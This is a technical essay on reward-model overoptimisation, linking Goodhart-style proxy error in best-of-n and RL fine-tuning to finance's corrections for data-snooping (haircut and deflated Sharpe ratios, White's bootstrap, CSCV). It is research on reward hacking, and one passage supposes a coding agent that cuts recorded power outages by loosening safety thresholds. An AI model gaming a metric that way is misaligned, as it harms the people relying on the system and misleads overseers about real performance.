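Light-tailed errors alone don't explain why gold reward falls. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and gold reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises gold reward without limit. Because gold reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, Kwa and colleagues conclude that the errors there probably depended on quality, though they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

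The dependence can be subtle. In one of their examples, gold reward follows a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 if gold reward is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. At every level of quality the error averages zero, and its tails are light. But only mediocre responses can be overrated, so they take over at high scores. The average gold reward of responses that pass the threshold is 0.74 for a threshold of 1 and 0.32 for a threshold of 4. For still higher thresholds it climbs slowly towards 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as zero, but selection continues to favour the best of the mediocre responses.)

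The case for extremal Goodhart therefore rests partly on elimination, and nobody in these studies identifies which features of the responses were responsible.

### Capable agents with fixed objectives

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues consider an agent whose search can reach outcomes far outside ordinary experience. In a simplified version of their model, a share $s$ of all possible outcomes is safe. Any given outcome is attainable with probability $p$, and the designer has to specify the reward before knowing which ones are. The agent does know, and obtains the attainable outcome with the highest proxy reward. For that outcome to be safe with probability $v$, the proxy must contain at least

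$$\frac{1}{p}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{s}+(1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-s}\right]$$

bits of information about the true reward. The expression in brackets is roughly the information needed to find a safe outcome in one situation. The factor $1/p$ appears because the designer has to provide for every situation that might arise.

If 1% of outcomes are safe and the designer wants a 90% chance of safety, the bracket is 5.5 bits. If $p$ is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 5.5 million bits. A comparison between two responses provides at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 5.5 million comparisons.

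With less information, a capable agent does worse than one that acts without knowing anything about its environment or objective. The ignorant agent is fairly safe because it achieves almost nothing. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition, even a little information can support a useful proxy if the agent optimises weakly enough. In their model, performance can therefore rise above the starting level and then fall below it as optimisation strengthens.

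The fall depends on the assumption that most outcomes the agent can reach are worse than those of an ignorant policy. This is plausible in the example of a coding agent that manages a power grid and reduces recorded outages by loosening the safety thresholds. It is less plausible for best-of-n, which chooses among responses that the starting policy would write anyway. In Aouad and colleagues' model, using an uninformative score to choose among relevant responses does no harm, because the chosen response is as good as the average one.

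### Would more data remove the error?

Finance's corrections for selection luck address errors caused by a limited record. A reward model's error is of this type if more comparisons of the same kind would remove it. A longer record removes the error in an ordinary backtest, because a worthless strategy's Sharpe ratio approaches zero as the record grows. If more data of the same kind would not remove the error, as with Bastani and colleagues' straight line, a sampling correction cannot help.

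New labels also won't help if they reward the wrong thing. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe that reward functions often combine people's final goals with their beliefs about how to achieve them, and give an example in which even a slight confusion of the two leads to severe misalignment. If annotators share a mistaken belief about how to achieve a goal, new labels will repeat it.

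In the experiments, true performance fell less when the reward model was trained on more comparisons, so more data could remove some of the error. But in Gao and colleagues' study, it also fell less with larger reward models trained on the same data, which suggests that part of the error came from limits on what the smaller models could learn, and not only from which comparisons they saw.

A correction based on sampling noise may miss an error even if more data would remove it. Bastani and colleagues show that regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting extreme patterns, can bias predictions where data are scarce. Suppose that very long answers deserve a penalty of two points, and that a regularised reward model learns a fraction $k/(k+100)$ of this penalty from $k$ examples. It learns about 0.18 points from ten examples and 1.82 from 1,000, so more data nearly removes the bias.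 But a new model trained on a fresh dataset with another ten examples would again learn about 0.18. The bias therefore belongs to the recurring part of the error, $b$.

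## Correcting for the number of trials

Finance's corrections for selection luck compare the best result with what luck alone would have produced among all the candidates tried. Some need only the number of candidates, while others need every candidate's results. All correct for $e$, the part of the error that would change with a new sample.

### Adjusting the p-values

A p-value is the probability that a worthless strategy would produce a result at least as extreme as the observed one. With a cut-off of 5%, one worthless strategy in twenty passes on average. If someone tests $N$ independent worthless strategies, the probability that at least one has a p-value of $p$ or lower is $1-(1-p)^N$. For ten strategies and a p-value of 0.05, this probability is about 40%.

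*Backtesting* (Harvey and Liu, 2015) applies three corrections to the same six p-values. Bonferroni's method multiplies every p-value by the number of tests $M$, up to a maximum of 1. Holm's method multiplies the smallest by $M$, the next by $M-1$ and so on, then raises any result lower than the previous one to match it. Both limit the family-wise error rate, the probability of making at least one false discovery.

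The third method, named BHY after Benjamini, Hochberg and Yekutieli, limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false discoveries among the strategies that pass. It multiplies the $i$-th smallest p-value by $M\,c(M)/i$, where $c(M)=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1M$. It then lowers any result that is higher than the one after it.

| Original p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | BHY |
|---|---|---|---|
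| 0.0050 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.0496 |
| 0.0090 | 0.054 | 0.045 | 0.0496 |
| 0.0128 | 0.077 | 0.051 | 0.0496 |
| 0.0135 | 0.081 | 0.051 | 0.0496 |
| 0.0450 | 0.270 | 0.090 | 0.060 |
| 0.0600 | 0.360 | 0.090 | 0.060 |

At a 5% cut-off, five strategies pass without a correction, four with BHY, two with Holm and one with Bonferroni. (Harvey and Liu leave the largest p-value unadjusted under BHY. Applying the multiplier to it as well would raise the last two figures to 0.13 and 0.15, without changing how many pass.)

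Harvey and Liu recommend BHY for finance because an asset manager who holds many strategies can tolerate a few worthless ones, whereas a space mission may fail because of a single faulty part. However, BHY is more lenient than Bonferroni only for the runners-up, and it gives the best of the six strategies a higher p-value. Someone who keeps only the best strategy has more reason to care about the family-wise error rate, which is why White (2000) chose this stricter standard in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*.

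### The haircut Sharpe ratio

Investors often cut a backtested Sharpe ratio by half to allow for data mining. Harvey and Liu replace this rule of thumb with a calculation. They multiply the annual Sharpe ratio by the square root of the number of years, which gives a t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error), and find its p-value. They then adjust the p-value for the number of tests and convert it back to a Sharpe ratio. The haircut is the percentage difference between the original Sharpe ratio and this lower one.

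For example, a Sharpe ratio of 0.75 over 20 years has a p-value of 0.0008. If that ratio was the best of 200 independent trials, the adjusted p-value is 0.15. In a single test, a Sharpe ratio of 0.32 would have the same p-value, so the correction reduces the Sharpe ratio by 57%.

Harvey and Liu also calculate the haircut for three well-known strategies under different assumptions about the number of trials. The first buys stocks with high earnings relative to their price, the second buys recent winners, and the third bets on low-risk stocks against high-risk ones.

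| Strategy | Sharpe ratio | t-statistic | Haircut, 10 trials | 50 trials | 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings-to-price | 0.43 | 2.99 | 27% | 50% | 62% |
| Momentum | 0.67 | 4.70 | 11% | 19% | 23% |
| Betting against beta | 0.78 | 7.29 | 5% | 8% | 9% |

The haircut is not proportional because of the shape of the normal distribution's tail. For a large t-statistic $t$, the p-value falls roughly as $e^{-t^2/2}$. Multiplying it by $N$ is therefore roughly the same as subtracting $2\ln N$ from $t^2$:

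$$t_{\text{adjusted}} \approx \sqrt{t^2 - 2\ln N}.$$

With 50 trials, the correction subtracts 7.8 from $t^2$. That is most of the earnings strategy's 8.9, but only a small part of the 53 for betting against beta. The 50% rule therefore cuts too little from weak strategies and too much from strong ones.

### Bootstrapping all the candidates together

Bonferroni, Holm and this version of BHY remain valid however the tests are correlated. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (Koshiyama and Firoozye, 2019) points out that these methods must therefore allow for the worst case, so they often miss strategies that have real skill. White's Reality Check instead estimates the correlations from the data.

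Let $\bar f_k$ be the average daily return of strategy $k$ above a benchmark over $n$ days. The test statistic is

$$V = \sqrt n\,\max_k \bar f_k .$$

White then draws $n$ days at random from the record, with replacement and in blocks of consecutive days, and computes each strategy's average $\bar f_k^*$ on those days. Subtracting the original average gives a simulated world in which no strategy beats the benchmark. The best result in that world is

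$$V^* = \sqrt n\,\max_k\left(\bar f_k^* - \bar f_k\right).$$

White repeats this several hundred times. The p-value is the share of resamples in which $V^*$ exceeds $V$. Every strategy uses the same resampled days, so two nearly identical strategies rise and fall together, and the pair is little more likely than one of them alone to produce a high result by luck.

In White's own example, 29 indicators taken three at a time give 3,654 models for predicting the next day's return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The best model had a p-value of 0.107 when White tested it alone, which some researchers would call borderline evidence. Accounting for the whole search raised the p-value to 0.367, and Bonferroni's method would have raised it to 1.

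In *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap* (1998), Sullivan, Timmermann and White applied the method to a famous result. Earlier researchers had tested 26 trading rules on 90 years of the Dow Jones index, and every rule had beaten holding cash. Sullivan and colleagues assembled 7,846 rules of kinds investors had used over the period. For 1897 to 1986, the best rules still beat the benchmark after the correction. For the next ten years, the corrected p-value of the best rule was nearly 12%. So luck in choosing among many rules does not explain the older result, but passing the correction did not guarantee that the profits would last.

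White's method works less well when the search includes many poor strategies. Its simulations assume that every strategy performs exactly as well as the benchmark, so random variation in a strategy with no chance of winning can still raise the threshold for passing the test. Peter Hansen's test of superior predictive ability re-centres the simulated results to reduce this effect, which makes real skill easier to detect, according to *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (Yin, Miki and colleagues, 2026). Koshiyama and Firoozye describe an extension by Romano and Wolf that removes the strategies that pass and repeats the test on the rest, to find every strategy that beats the benchmark.

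### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and Lopez de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, combine a correction for the number of trials with one for returns that are not normally distributed. Let $\widehat{SR}$ be the Sharpe ratio per period, without annualising, from $T$ returns with skewness $\lambda$ and kurtosis $\kappa$. Its standard error $s$ is given by

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{T-1}\left(1+\frac{\kappa-1}{4}\,\widehat{SR}^{\,2}-\lambda\,\widehat{SR}\right),$$

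and the deflated Sharpe ratio is

$$DSR = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\widehat{SR}-SR_0}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below $x$. The bar is

$$SR_0 = \sqrt{\mathcal V}\;m_N .$$

Here $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws, computed with the same approximation as before, and $\mathcal V$ is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the trials. The result is the probability that the strategy's true Sharpe ratio exceeds $SR_0$.

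Skewness is negative when large losses are more common than large gains, and kurtosis measures how often extreme returns occur (it is 3 for a normal distribution). For a profitable strategy, negative skewness and high kurtosis both increase the standard error $s$. Lopez de Prado (2017) compares two funds with the same annual Sharpe ratio of 1.59, or 0.46 a month. The standard error of the monthly ratio is 0.22 for the fund with normal returns and 0.34 for the fund with non-normal returns. Before any correction for the number of trials, the probability that the true Sharpe ratio is above zero is 98% for the first fund and 91% for the second.

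A trading study from November 2026 shows how high the bar can rise. Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, tested whether language models that read company news can predict stock returns. They logged every variant they evaluated, including filters, models and trading strategies, and had reached 545 trials when they tested the strategies on 139 days from 2026. The best one had a Sharpe ratio of 1.50 a year after costs, or 0.0945 a day. Many of the logged trials had scores other than Sharpe ratios, so the researchers used the theoretical variance of a single estimate for $\mathcal V$:

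$$\sqrt{\mathcal V} = \sqrt{\frac{1+0.0945^2/2}{138}} = 0.0853.$$

For 545 trials $m_N$ is 3.08, so the bar is $3.08\times0.0853$, or 0.263 a day. This is a Sharpe ratio of 4.2 a year. If the strategy's returns were normal, the deflated Sharpe ratio would be

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.0945-0.263}{0.0853}\right)=\Phi(-1.97)=0.024,$$

which matches the figure that Dehkordi and colleagues report. Without the correction, the probability that the true Sharpe ratio is above zero would be 87%.

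With this choice of $\mathcal V$ and normal returns, the formula reduces to $\Phi(t-m_N)$, where $t$ is the t-statistic, here 1.11. To reach a deflated Sharpe ratio of 95%, $t$ would have to exceed $m_N$ by 1.64, which would take an annualised Sharpe ratio of about 6.7. Bonferroni's method at the 5% level would require about 5.2. The deflated Sharpe ratio is stricter because it tests whether the true Sharpe ratio exceeds the best result expected by luck from worthless strategies. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 would be well worth owning but would fail this test.

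The count of 545 is also too high for this purpose. Most of the logged choices used earlier data, and the researchers had sealed the 2026 results until they had fixed their plans. Luck in the earlier data cannot inflate a Sharpe ratio measured on new data, so the relevant trials are the strategies compared on the 139 test days. Dehkordi and colleagues list 12 main ones, including two benchmarks. With $N=12$, the deflated Sharpe ratio rises to about 0.29, so the best strategy still fails, but by much less.

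The correction better explains what happened in their later exploratory work. Some trading rules they found had Sharpe ratios of up to 6.8 before costs in a validation quarter of 59 trading days. The log held 1,620 trials by the end of that work, and with that many trials over so short a period, the bar would be an annualised Sharpe ratio of about 7.4. All of those trading rules lost money after costs in the test period.

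### Effective trials and hidden trials

Correlated trials produce less selection luck than the same number of independent ones. The effective number of trials is the number of independent trials that would produce the same amount. Suppose that the errors of every pair of candidates have a correlation of $\rho$. Each error then consists of a part that all the candidates share and a part of its own, which has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times the total. The shared part has no influence on which candidate wins, so the expected luck is

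$$\sqrt{1-\rho}\;m_N .$$

With $\rho=0.5$, a thousand trials produce about as much luck as 55 independent ones. With $\rho=0.9$, they produce no more than four.

Real searches can be just as repetitive. In White's example, correcting for the search over 3,654 models raised the p-value from 0.107 to 0.367. Solving $1-(1-0.107)^N=0.367$ gives $N\approx4$, so at that level of significance the models were equivalent to about four independent ones. Bailey and colleagues searched 8,800 trading rules on random prices and found a best Sharpe ratio of 1.27, which is what one would expect from about 100 independent trials. That estimate comes from a single run, and the true figure could easily be 30 or 400. Another way to estimate the number of independent trials is to group strategies whose returns move together and count the groups, but the count depends on how similar two strategies must be to share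 a group.

An error in $N$ matters less in large searches, because $m_N$ grows slowly. Tripling the number of trials from 545 to 1,620 raises $m_N$ only from 3.08 to 3.39. An error matters more when the reported number is small. If a researcher tried 100 versions of the earnings strategy but reported only ten, the haircut would be 27% instead of 62%.

None of these methods works when trials are hidden, because Bonferroni's method requires the number of trials and White's bootstrap requires the returns of every rejected strategy. *Backtest overfitting in financial markets* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2016) says that investment proposals omit the number of trials as routinely as academic articles do. AQR's *Machine Learning* says the key is for researchers to disclose the results they discarded.

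Even an honest researcher may not know how many trials to correct for. Sullivan and colleagues point out that investors tend to remember rules that did well and forget the others. A researcher who tests a single popular rule may therefore be testing one selected from thousands that other people tried on the same prices. Koshiyama and Firoozye ask whether analysts' results should be penalised for each other's tests, and whether anyone can study markets without already knowing some of their history.

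White's bootstrap is a partial remedy for teams that cooperate. If one researcher passes on the best result so far, the highest value in each resample, and the settings that generated the resamples, another can extend the search and update the p-value without learning which strategies the first one tried.

### A bar for the best response

The finance papers do not work out a counterpart for reward models, so the following examples are arithmetic, not experimental results. If all responses to a prompt were equally good, their proxy rewards would differ only by error, with some standard deviation $\sigma$. The highest of $n$ rewards would then be $\sigma m_n above the mean on average, which is the counterpart of $SR_0$.

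$\sigma$ is hard to estimate. Using the spread of the $n$ scores makes the bar useless, because if the scores are normal, the best one will on average equal the bar whether the scores are all signal, all noise or a mixture. For example, in the additive model where gold reward and noise each have a variance of one, the scores have a standard deviation of 1.41, so the bar for 100 scores is $2.51\times1.41\approx3.55$. The best of 100 is also 3.55 above the mean on average. The deflated Sharpe ratio has a similar weakness if $\mathcal V$ comes from the spread across trials that differ in skill, because the real differences raise the bar.

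Analysts can avoid this problem in finance because each strategy has many returns, and the variation in those returns gives the standard error of the strategy's Sharpe ratio without using the other strategies. A reward model gives each response only one score, so to measure $e$, developers would have to train more reward models on fresh comparisons and see how much the response's score changed.

If they did this in the additive example and found that $\sigma$ was one, the bar would be 2.51. The winner would exceed it by 1.04, showing that the responses differ in quality. But that margin would be smaller than the winner's expected gold gain of 1.77, because the bar is calculated as if all the responses were equally good, and luck would then play a larger part in the choice.

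### A bar for the best checkpoint

Checkpoints are more like trading strategies, because each one has scores on many prompts. Suppose people compare each of 20 checkpoints with the starting policy on 500 prompts. A checkpoint that is no better than the starting policy will win half the comparisons on average, with a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. If the errors were independent, luck alone would give the best of 20 such checkpoints a win rate of about 54.2%.

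If the best checkpoint had a win rate of 57%, it would be 3.1 standard errors above 50%. Its p-value would be 0.0009 as a single test and about 0.017 after a Bonferroni correction. Developers could also use White's bootstrap, drawing the same prompts for every checkpoint to preserve the correlations between checkpoints. White notes that the method works for held-out data in general, for example to test whether a neural network chosen for its held-out performance really improves on a simpler model.

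The correction is much less useful if the scores are proxy rewards. Resampling the prompts leaves the reward model's parameters unchanged, so any error that affects most prompts appears in every resample. The bootstrap would show that average proxy reward has risen, which is already expected because training was meant to raise it. To include $e$, developers would have to resample the preference comparisons, retrain the reward model on each resample, and score every checkpoint again, and the recurring error $b$ would still remain.

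Yin and colleagues conclude that a strategy can pass every multiple-testing correction and still owe part of its result to the backtesting software. They ran 15 strategies through five simulation programs using identical data and trading costs. With costs set to zero, the programs agreed exactly, but with high costs, some strategies' total returns differed between programs by up to 3.7 percentage points. While checking other programs, they found one that divided the user's commission rate by 100 by default. A program that undercharges for trading will overstate the returns of strategies that trade often, and because it does so in every trial and every resample, correcting for the number of trials doesn't remove the error.

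### Counting trials in gradient training

Reinforcement learning has no list of candidates to count, because each update picks one direction from a continuum of possible changes. Neighbouring policies also share nearly all their errors, so they aren't independent trials. Counting the responses sampled in training doesn't help, because every update also changes the probability of responses that weren't sampled.

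Selection luck can be finite even with infinitely many candidates. Suppose a policy can move up to one unit from the start in any combination of ten independent directions, and the reward model's error along each direction is an independent standard normal draw. The error of a policy at position $x$ is then $w\cdot x$, where $w$ is the list of ten errors. Training moves the policy one unit in the direction of $w$, where the error equals the length of $w$, which is 3.08 on average. Picking the best of just under 600 independent trials would produce the same average luck.

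White similarly argues that the number of candidate models can grow with the amount of data without hiding a truly better one, provided the complexity of the whole collection stays under control. White supports this with a heuristic argument rather than a full proof.

Another possible substitute for $N$ comes from the KL divergence. For a policy that keeps only the best-scoring thousandth of the starting distribution, $\exp(D_{\mathrm{KL}})$ is exactly 1,000. For best-of-n, the standard formula gives a value close to $n/e$ when $n$ is large. With 100 samples, the value is about 37, and multiplying it by $e$ gives about 101.

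For other policies, $\exp(D_{\mathrm{KL}})$ can serve as an upper limit but not as a count of trials. Substituting it for $N$ in the simple bound $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ gives $\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the limit on how many standard deviations any policy can raise a sub-Gaussian error. It fails as a count because reinforcement learning also makes changes unrelated to reward. If training changed the phrasing of 500-token answers by 0.02 nats per token, the total would be 10 nats, equivalent to 22,000 trials, even if phrasing had no effect on the reward model's scores. At 100 nats, the count would be about $3\times10^{43}$ and the limit 14 standard deviations, which is too high to be useful in practice.

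Developers could get a better estimate by scoring the final policy with a reward model trained on different comparisons. The fall in score would show how much of the gain came from luck in the first set of comparisons, so they would no longer need to know $N$.

### What a common bar can decide

Subtracting the same amount from every candidate's score doesn't change which candidate wins. In the example with three responses, the proxy rewards were 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The third response still ranks first after any such subtraction, even though it had the lowest true quality. The p-value corrections also preserve the order of the candidates, although they can create ties.

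The deflated Sharpe ratio can change the order of strategies whose returns differ in skewness, kurtosis or length of record, because it adjusts for the uncertainty of each estimate separately from correcting for the number of trials. The new order is not always better. When two strategies have the same Sharpe ratio and both are below the threshold, the one with the more uncertain estimate gets the higher probability of exceeding it.

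A common bar can still change what people do. An investor can decline to trade if the best strategy fails, and a developer can keep the starting policy if no checkpoint passes. But as long as developers go on using the winner, its gold reward is the same with or without the correction, and so is the point at which more search starts to do harm. (A bar that rises during the search could also affect when the search stops.)

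Testing against the null hypothesis of no skill is also less informative for reward models. In finance, the best of thousands of strategies may well be worthless, as the trading rules appeared to be after 1986. A reward model that is 70% accurate on 10,000 held-out comparisons is 40 standard errors better than chance, and correcting for a million trials would reduce this only to 39.7, by the haircut approximation. But evidence that a reward model has some skill is weak evidence about the responses that a long search will select. In the three-response example, the proxy ranks most pairs correctly, yet a long search ends with a worse response than a single sample would give.

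A more useful null hypothesis would concern only the highest-scoring responses. Developers could test whether, among the top 0.1% of responses by proxy reward, a higher score still goes with a higher gold reward. They would need gold labels for those responses, because the number of trials cannot substitute for them.

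## Cross-validation and the probability of overfitting

Correcting for the number of trials mostly leaves the ranking of the candidates unchanged. Cross-validation tests that ranking by checking whether the candidate that scores best on one part of the data also does well on another.

The simplest form of cross-validation is a hold-out test, in which a researcher picks a strategy using part of the record and tests it on the rest. Bailey and colleagues object that researchers often know how markets behaved in the hold-out period, and that dividing a short record leaves too little data in either part. They cite advice against hold-out tests with fewer than 1,000 observations, or about 20 years of data for a strategy that trades weekly. They also object that a hold-out test ignores the number of trials, but this matters only if the researcher looks at the hold-out data more than once.

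### The steps of CSCV

Bailey and colleagues propose combinatorially symmetric cross-validation (CSCV), which uses every part of the record both to choose strategies and to test them.

1. Arrange the returns in a matrix with one column for each of the $N$ strategies and one row for each of the $T$ periods.
2. Cut the rows into $S$ blocks of equal length, where $S$ is even.
3. Take $S/2$ of the blocks as in-sample data and find the strategy with the highest Sharpe ratio on them. Any other measure of performance would also do.
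4. Rank all the strategies on the remaining blocks, from 1 for the worst to $N$ for the best. If the in-sample winner has rank $k$, compute its relative rank $\omega$ and the logit $\lambda$:

$$\omega=\frac{k}{N+1}, \qquad \lambda=\ln\frac{\omega}{1-\omega}.$$

5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every possible choice of $S/2$ blocks.

The logit is zero at the median rank, positive above it and negative below it. The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) is the share of splits in which the in-sample winner ranks below the median out of sample, and so has a negative logit.

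There are $\binom{S}{S/2}$ splits, which is 6 for $S=4$ and 924 for $S=12$. Bailey and colleagues recommend $S=16$ for most purposes, which gives 12,870 splits (misprinted as 12,780 in their preprint). With four years of daily returns, each of the 16 blocks covers a quarter of a year, long enough to preserve most short-term patterns in the returns.

### A case with six splits

Suppose a researcher has tried four strategies and divided the record into four blocks. The table gives each strategy's profit in each block, and total profit is the measure of performance.

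| Strategy | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | −3 | −2 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| C | −2 | −1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Strategy A has the highest profit on blocks 1 and 2, at 9. On blocks 3 and 4 it loses 5, the worst result of the four strategies, so its rank is 1, its relative rank is 0.2 and its logit is $\ln(0.2/0.8)$, or −1.39. The same calculation applies to the other splits.

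| In-sample blocks | Winner | In-sample profit | Out-of-sample profit | Out-of-sample rank | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | A | 9 | −5 | 1 | −1.39 |
| 1, 3 | B | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1.39 |
| 1, 4 | A | 3 | 1 | 2 | −0.41 |
| 2, 3 | B | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0.41 |
| 2, 4 | B | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1.39 |
| 3, 4 | C | 7 | −3 | 1 | −1.39 |

Three of the six logits are negative, so the PBO is 50%. The winners averaged 4.8 in-sample and 0.2 out of sample, while a strategy picked at random would have earned 1.9 on half the record.

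The PBO of 50% describes how reliable it is to pick the best performer from half of the data, not the probability that strategy B is a bad choice. B has the highest profit on the whole record, and every time it won on one half, it ranked above the median on the other.

### What different values mean

In one of Bailey and colleagues' examples, the in-sample winners had Sharpe ratios between 1 and 3, but 78% of them lost money out of sample, and the PBO was 74%. For a real investment strategy, only 3% of the winners lost money and the PBO was 4%. (One sentence in the preprint gives 0.04%.)

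They also applied CSCV to their search over 8,800 trading rules on random prices. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and the PBO was 55%. They then generated new prices with a real monthly pattern by raising the average return on the first five days of each month by a quarter of a standard deviation. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.54, but the PBO was only 13%. CSCV thus distinguished two searches whose best backtests looked similar.

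If strategies have no skill and their returns are independent over time, the in-sample winner is equally likely to have any rank out of sample. The expected PBO is then 50%, so a value near 50% suggests that the selection adds nothing. A simulation can give a much higher PBO if it first recentres every series to have the same average over the whole record, because a series that does better than that average in one half must then do worse in the other. The example code for an R package, *Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, does this with 100 series of random returns. The package's documentation describes the resulting PBO of 100% as expected, which can give the impression that worthless strategies should have a PBO of 100%.

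Bailey and colleagues recentre their simulated returns in the same way. They simulated 1,000 days of returns for 100 strategies, 99 with a Sharpe ratio of zero and one with a Sharpe ratio of 1, and found a PBO between 70% and 80%. Raising that last strategy's Sharpe ratio to 2 lowered the PBO to between 10% and 20%. Doubling the number of days reduced the two ranges to 40–50% and 0–4%, while doubling the number of strategies raised them to 75–85% and 20–30%.

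"The Probability of Backtest Overfitting" checks the accuracy of combinatorially symmetric cross-validation (CSCV) by comparing its average estimate across simulations with a probability calculated from extreme value theory. The average error was 2.1 percentage points, and the largest was 9.9, where CSCV gave 24.7% instead of 14.8%. Because the simulations fixed each strategy's Sharpe ratio over the whole record, they don't test how CSCV performs when luck affects the whole record, as it does in practice.

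### Why thousands of splits give little precision

Bailey and colleagues calculate that 12,870 splits give the estimated probability of backtest overfitting a standard error below half a percentage point. Their formula assumes independent observations, but all the splits reuse the same 16 blocks of data. Koshiyama and Firoozye criticise combinatorially symmetric cross-validation, the method that generates these splits, for overlooking how strongly its out-of-sample sets are correlated.

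The case of two strategies shows how much this matters. Let $D$ be the first strategy's total lead over the second on the whole record. For a given split, let $E$ be its in-sample lead minus its out-of-sample lead. The two leads are then

$$\frac{D+E}{2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{D-E}{2}.$$

The in-sample winner loses out of sample when these have opposite signs, which happens when $|E|>|D|$. Across all the splits, $E$ averages zero, and its standard deviation equals the standard error of $D$ estimated from the blocks. With many blocks $E$ is also roughly normal, so

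$$\text{PBO}\approx P\left(|Z|>|t|\right),$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal draw and $t$ is $D$ divided by its standard error. This is the ordinary two-sided p-value for a difference between the two strategies.

If the two strategies are equally good, their PBO is therefore about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%. It averages 50%, but it will be below 5% about one time in twenty, and adding more splits of the same record won't change that. When there are many strategies, no such simple formula applies, but the same problem remains, because a worthless strategy that was lucky throughout the record will do well in both halves of most splits.

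### Limits of the method

PBO is based on rank, so it can be close to zero even when every strategy loses money. Bailey and colleagues recommend also reporting how often the in-sample winner makes a loss. Conversely, if all the strategies are about equally profitable, the winner's out-of-sample rank is mostly luck and PBO is high, even though any of them would have been a good investment.

The result also depends on which strategies are in the matrix. Hiding failed trials biases the winner's rank, as does adding trials that are bound to fail. Suppose the researcher in the example with four strategies adds four more that lose 10 in every block. The new strategies always take the bottom four places, so every in-sample winner is still one of the original four and now ranks in the top four of eight out of sample. The PBO falls from 50% to zero, even though the researcher chooses the same strategies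 and makes the same profits.

Some searches use the results of earlier trials to decide what to try next. For these, Bailey and colleagues recommend including only the final result of each search. They also warn against searching for the strategy with the lowest PBO, since this leads to overfitting on the test itself.

CSCV takes each strategy's returns as given. If a strategy contains a forecasting model that a researcher fitted to the whole record, its returns are inflated in both halves of every split. CSCV tests the choice between strategies and cannot detect overfitting within each one. It also does not correct for a backtest that ignores trading costs, or show how a strategy would perform in market conditions absent from the record.

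### Combinatorial purged cross-validation

A similarly named method, combinatorial purged cross-validation (CPCV), refits the model for each split. *Hopfield Networks for Asset Allocation* (2024) uses CPCV to test a method of building portfolios. The paper divides the data into ten blocks and uses eight of them for testing in each split, which gives 45 splits. Each block is tested in 36 splits, so the results can be joined into 36 complete backtests. Their spread shows how much performance depends on the data used to fit the model.

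"Purging" removes training observations that overlap in time with the test data. For example, a training observation whose outcome is the next month's return may share several weeks with a test period that starts tomorrow. An "embargo" adds a gap between training and test data to reduce the effect of correlation between neighbouring days. The portfolio study set both periods to 21 days, about a month of trading.

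The usual alternative to CPCV is walk-forward testing, in which a researcher fits a strategy on one window of data, tests it on the next period, and then moves both forward. According to *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (2025), a 2024 comparison by Arian, Norouzi and Seco found that CPCV was better at reducing the risk of overfitting, although walk-forward testing remains the industry standard for realistic simulations. Walk-forward testing produces only one sequence of results, so a lucky period can have a large effect. But unlike CPCV, it never fits a model on data from after the test period, so it is closer to what an investor could have done at the time.

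### Three versions for reward models

For reward models, the meaning of the test depends on what changes between the two halves. The easiest version keeps one reward model and splits the prompts. Each column of the matrix is a checkpoint, each row is a prompt, and each entry is the proxy reward for that checkpoint's response. A high PBO would mean that the choice of checkpoint depends on which prompts the developers happened to use. With only two checkpoints, the method is little more than an ordinary test of whether their average proxy rewards differ.

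Including every checkpoint from one training run can also make the PBO misleadingly low. The checkpoints are intermediate steps of a guided search, and the early ones usually have low proxy rewards in both halves. Like the four losing strategies, they lower the median, so the winner ranks above it.

A second version splits the preference comparisons in half and trains a separate reward model on each half. One model picks the winner and the other ranks it. If the comparisons are divided into four blocks, developers need only six reward models, because each model picks the winner in one split and ranks the winner when the halves are swapped. With 16 blocks, they would need 12,870. As in purging, all the comparisons about the same prompt should be in the same block, or the halves will share information that they would not share with new data.

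In best-of-n, the starting policy writes the candidate responses without using the comparisons, so developers can score the same responses with every reward model. Reinforcement learning is harder to test because a policy optimised against a reward model trained on all the comparisons may already exploit chance errors from both halves. Developers would have to repeat the policy training for each half, as Bai and colleagues did for their single split. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading* (2022) similarly trains trading agents on each combinatorial split and uses their validation returns to estimate the probability of overfitting.

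Retraining the reward model on a new sample can reveal $e$, the part of the error that changes with the sample, but not $b$, the part that recurs. Suppose that gold reward, $b$ and $e$ are independent and normal, with variances of 1, 2 and 1. Two reward models trained on separate data would then have a correlation of 0.75. If one of them picked the best of 100 responses, the other would rank that response below the median only about 0.5% of the time, so the PBO would be about 0.5%. Yet only a quarter of the gain in proxy reward would come from gold reward. If gold reward had no variance and $b$ had a variance of 3, the PBO would be the same, but none of the gain would come from gold reward.

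The third version chooses a winner by proxy reward and ranks it by independent gold labels. Only this version can detect errors shared by all the preference data, and only if the gold labels don't share them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* reports that users tend to prefer long responses and that reward models can learn this bias. Asking more users to compare responses in the same way would therefore miss the bias, but checking whether the responses are correct might reveal it.

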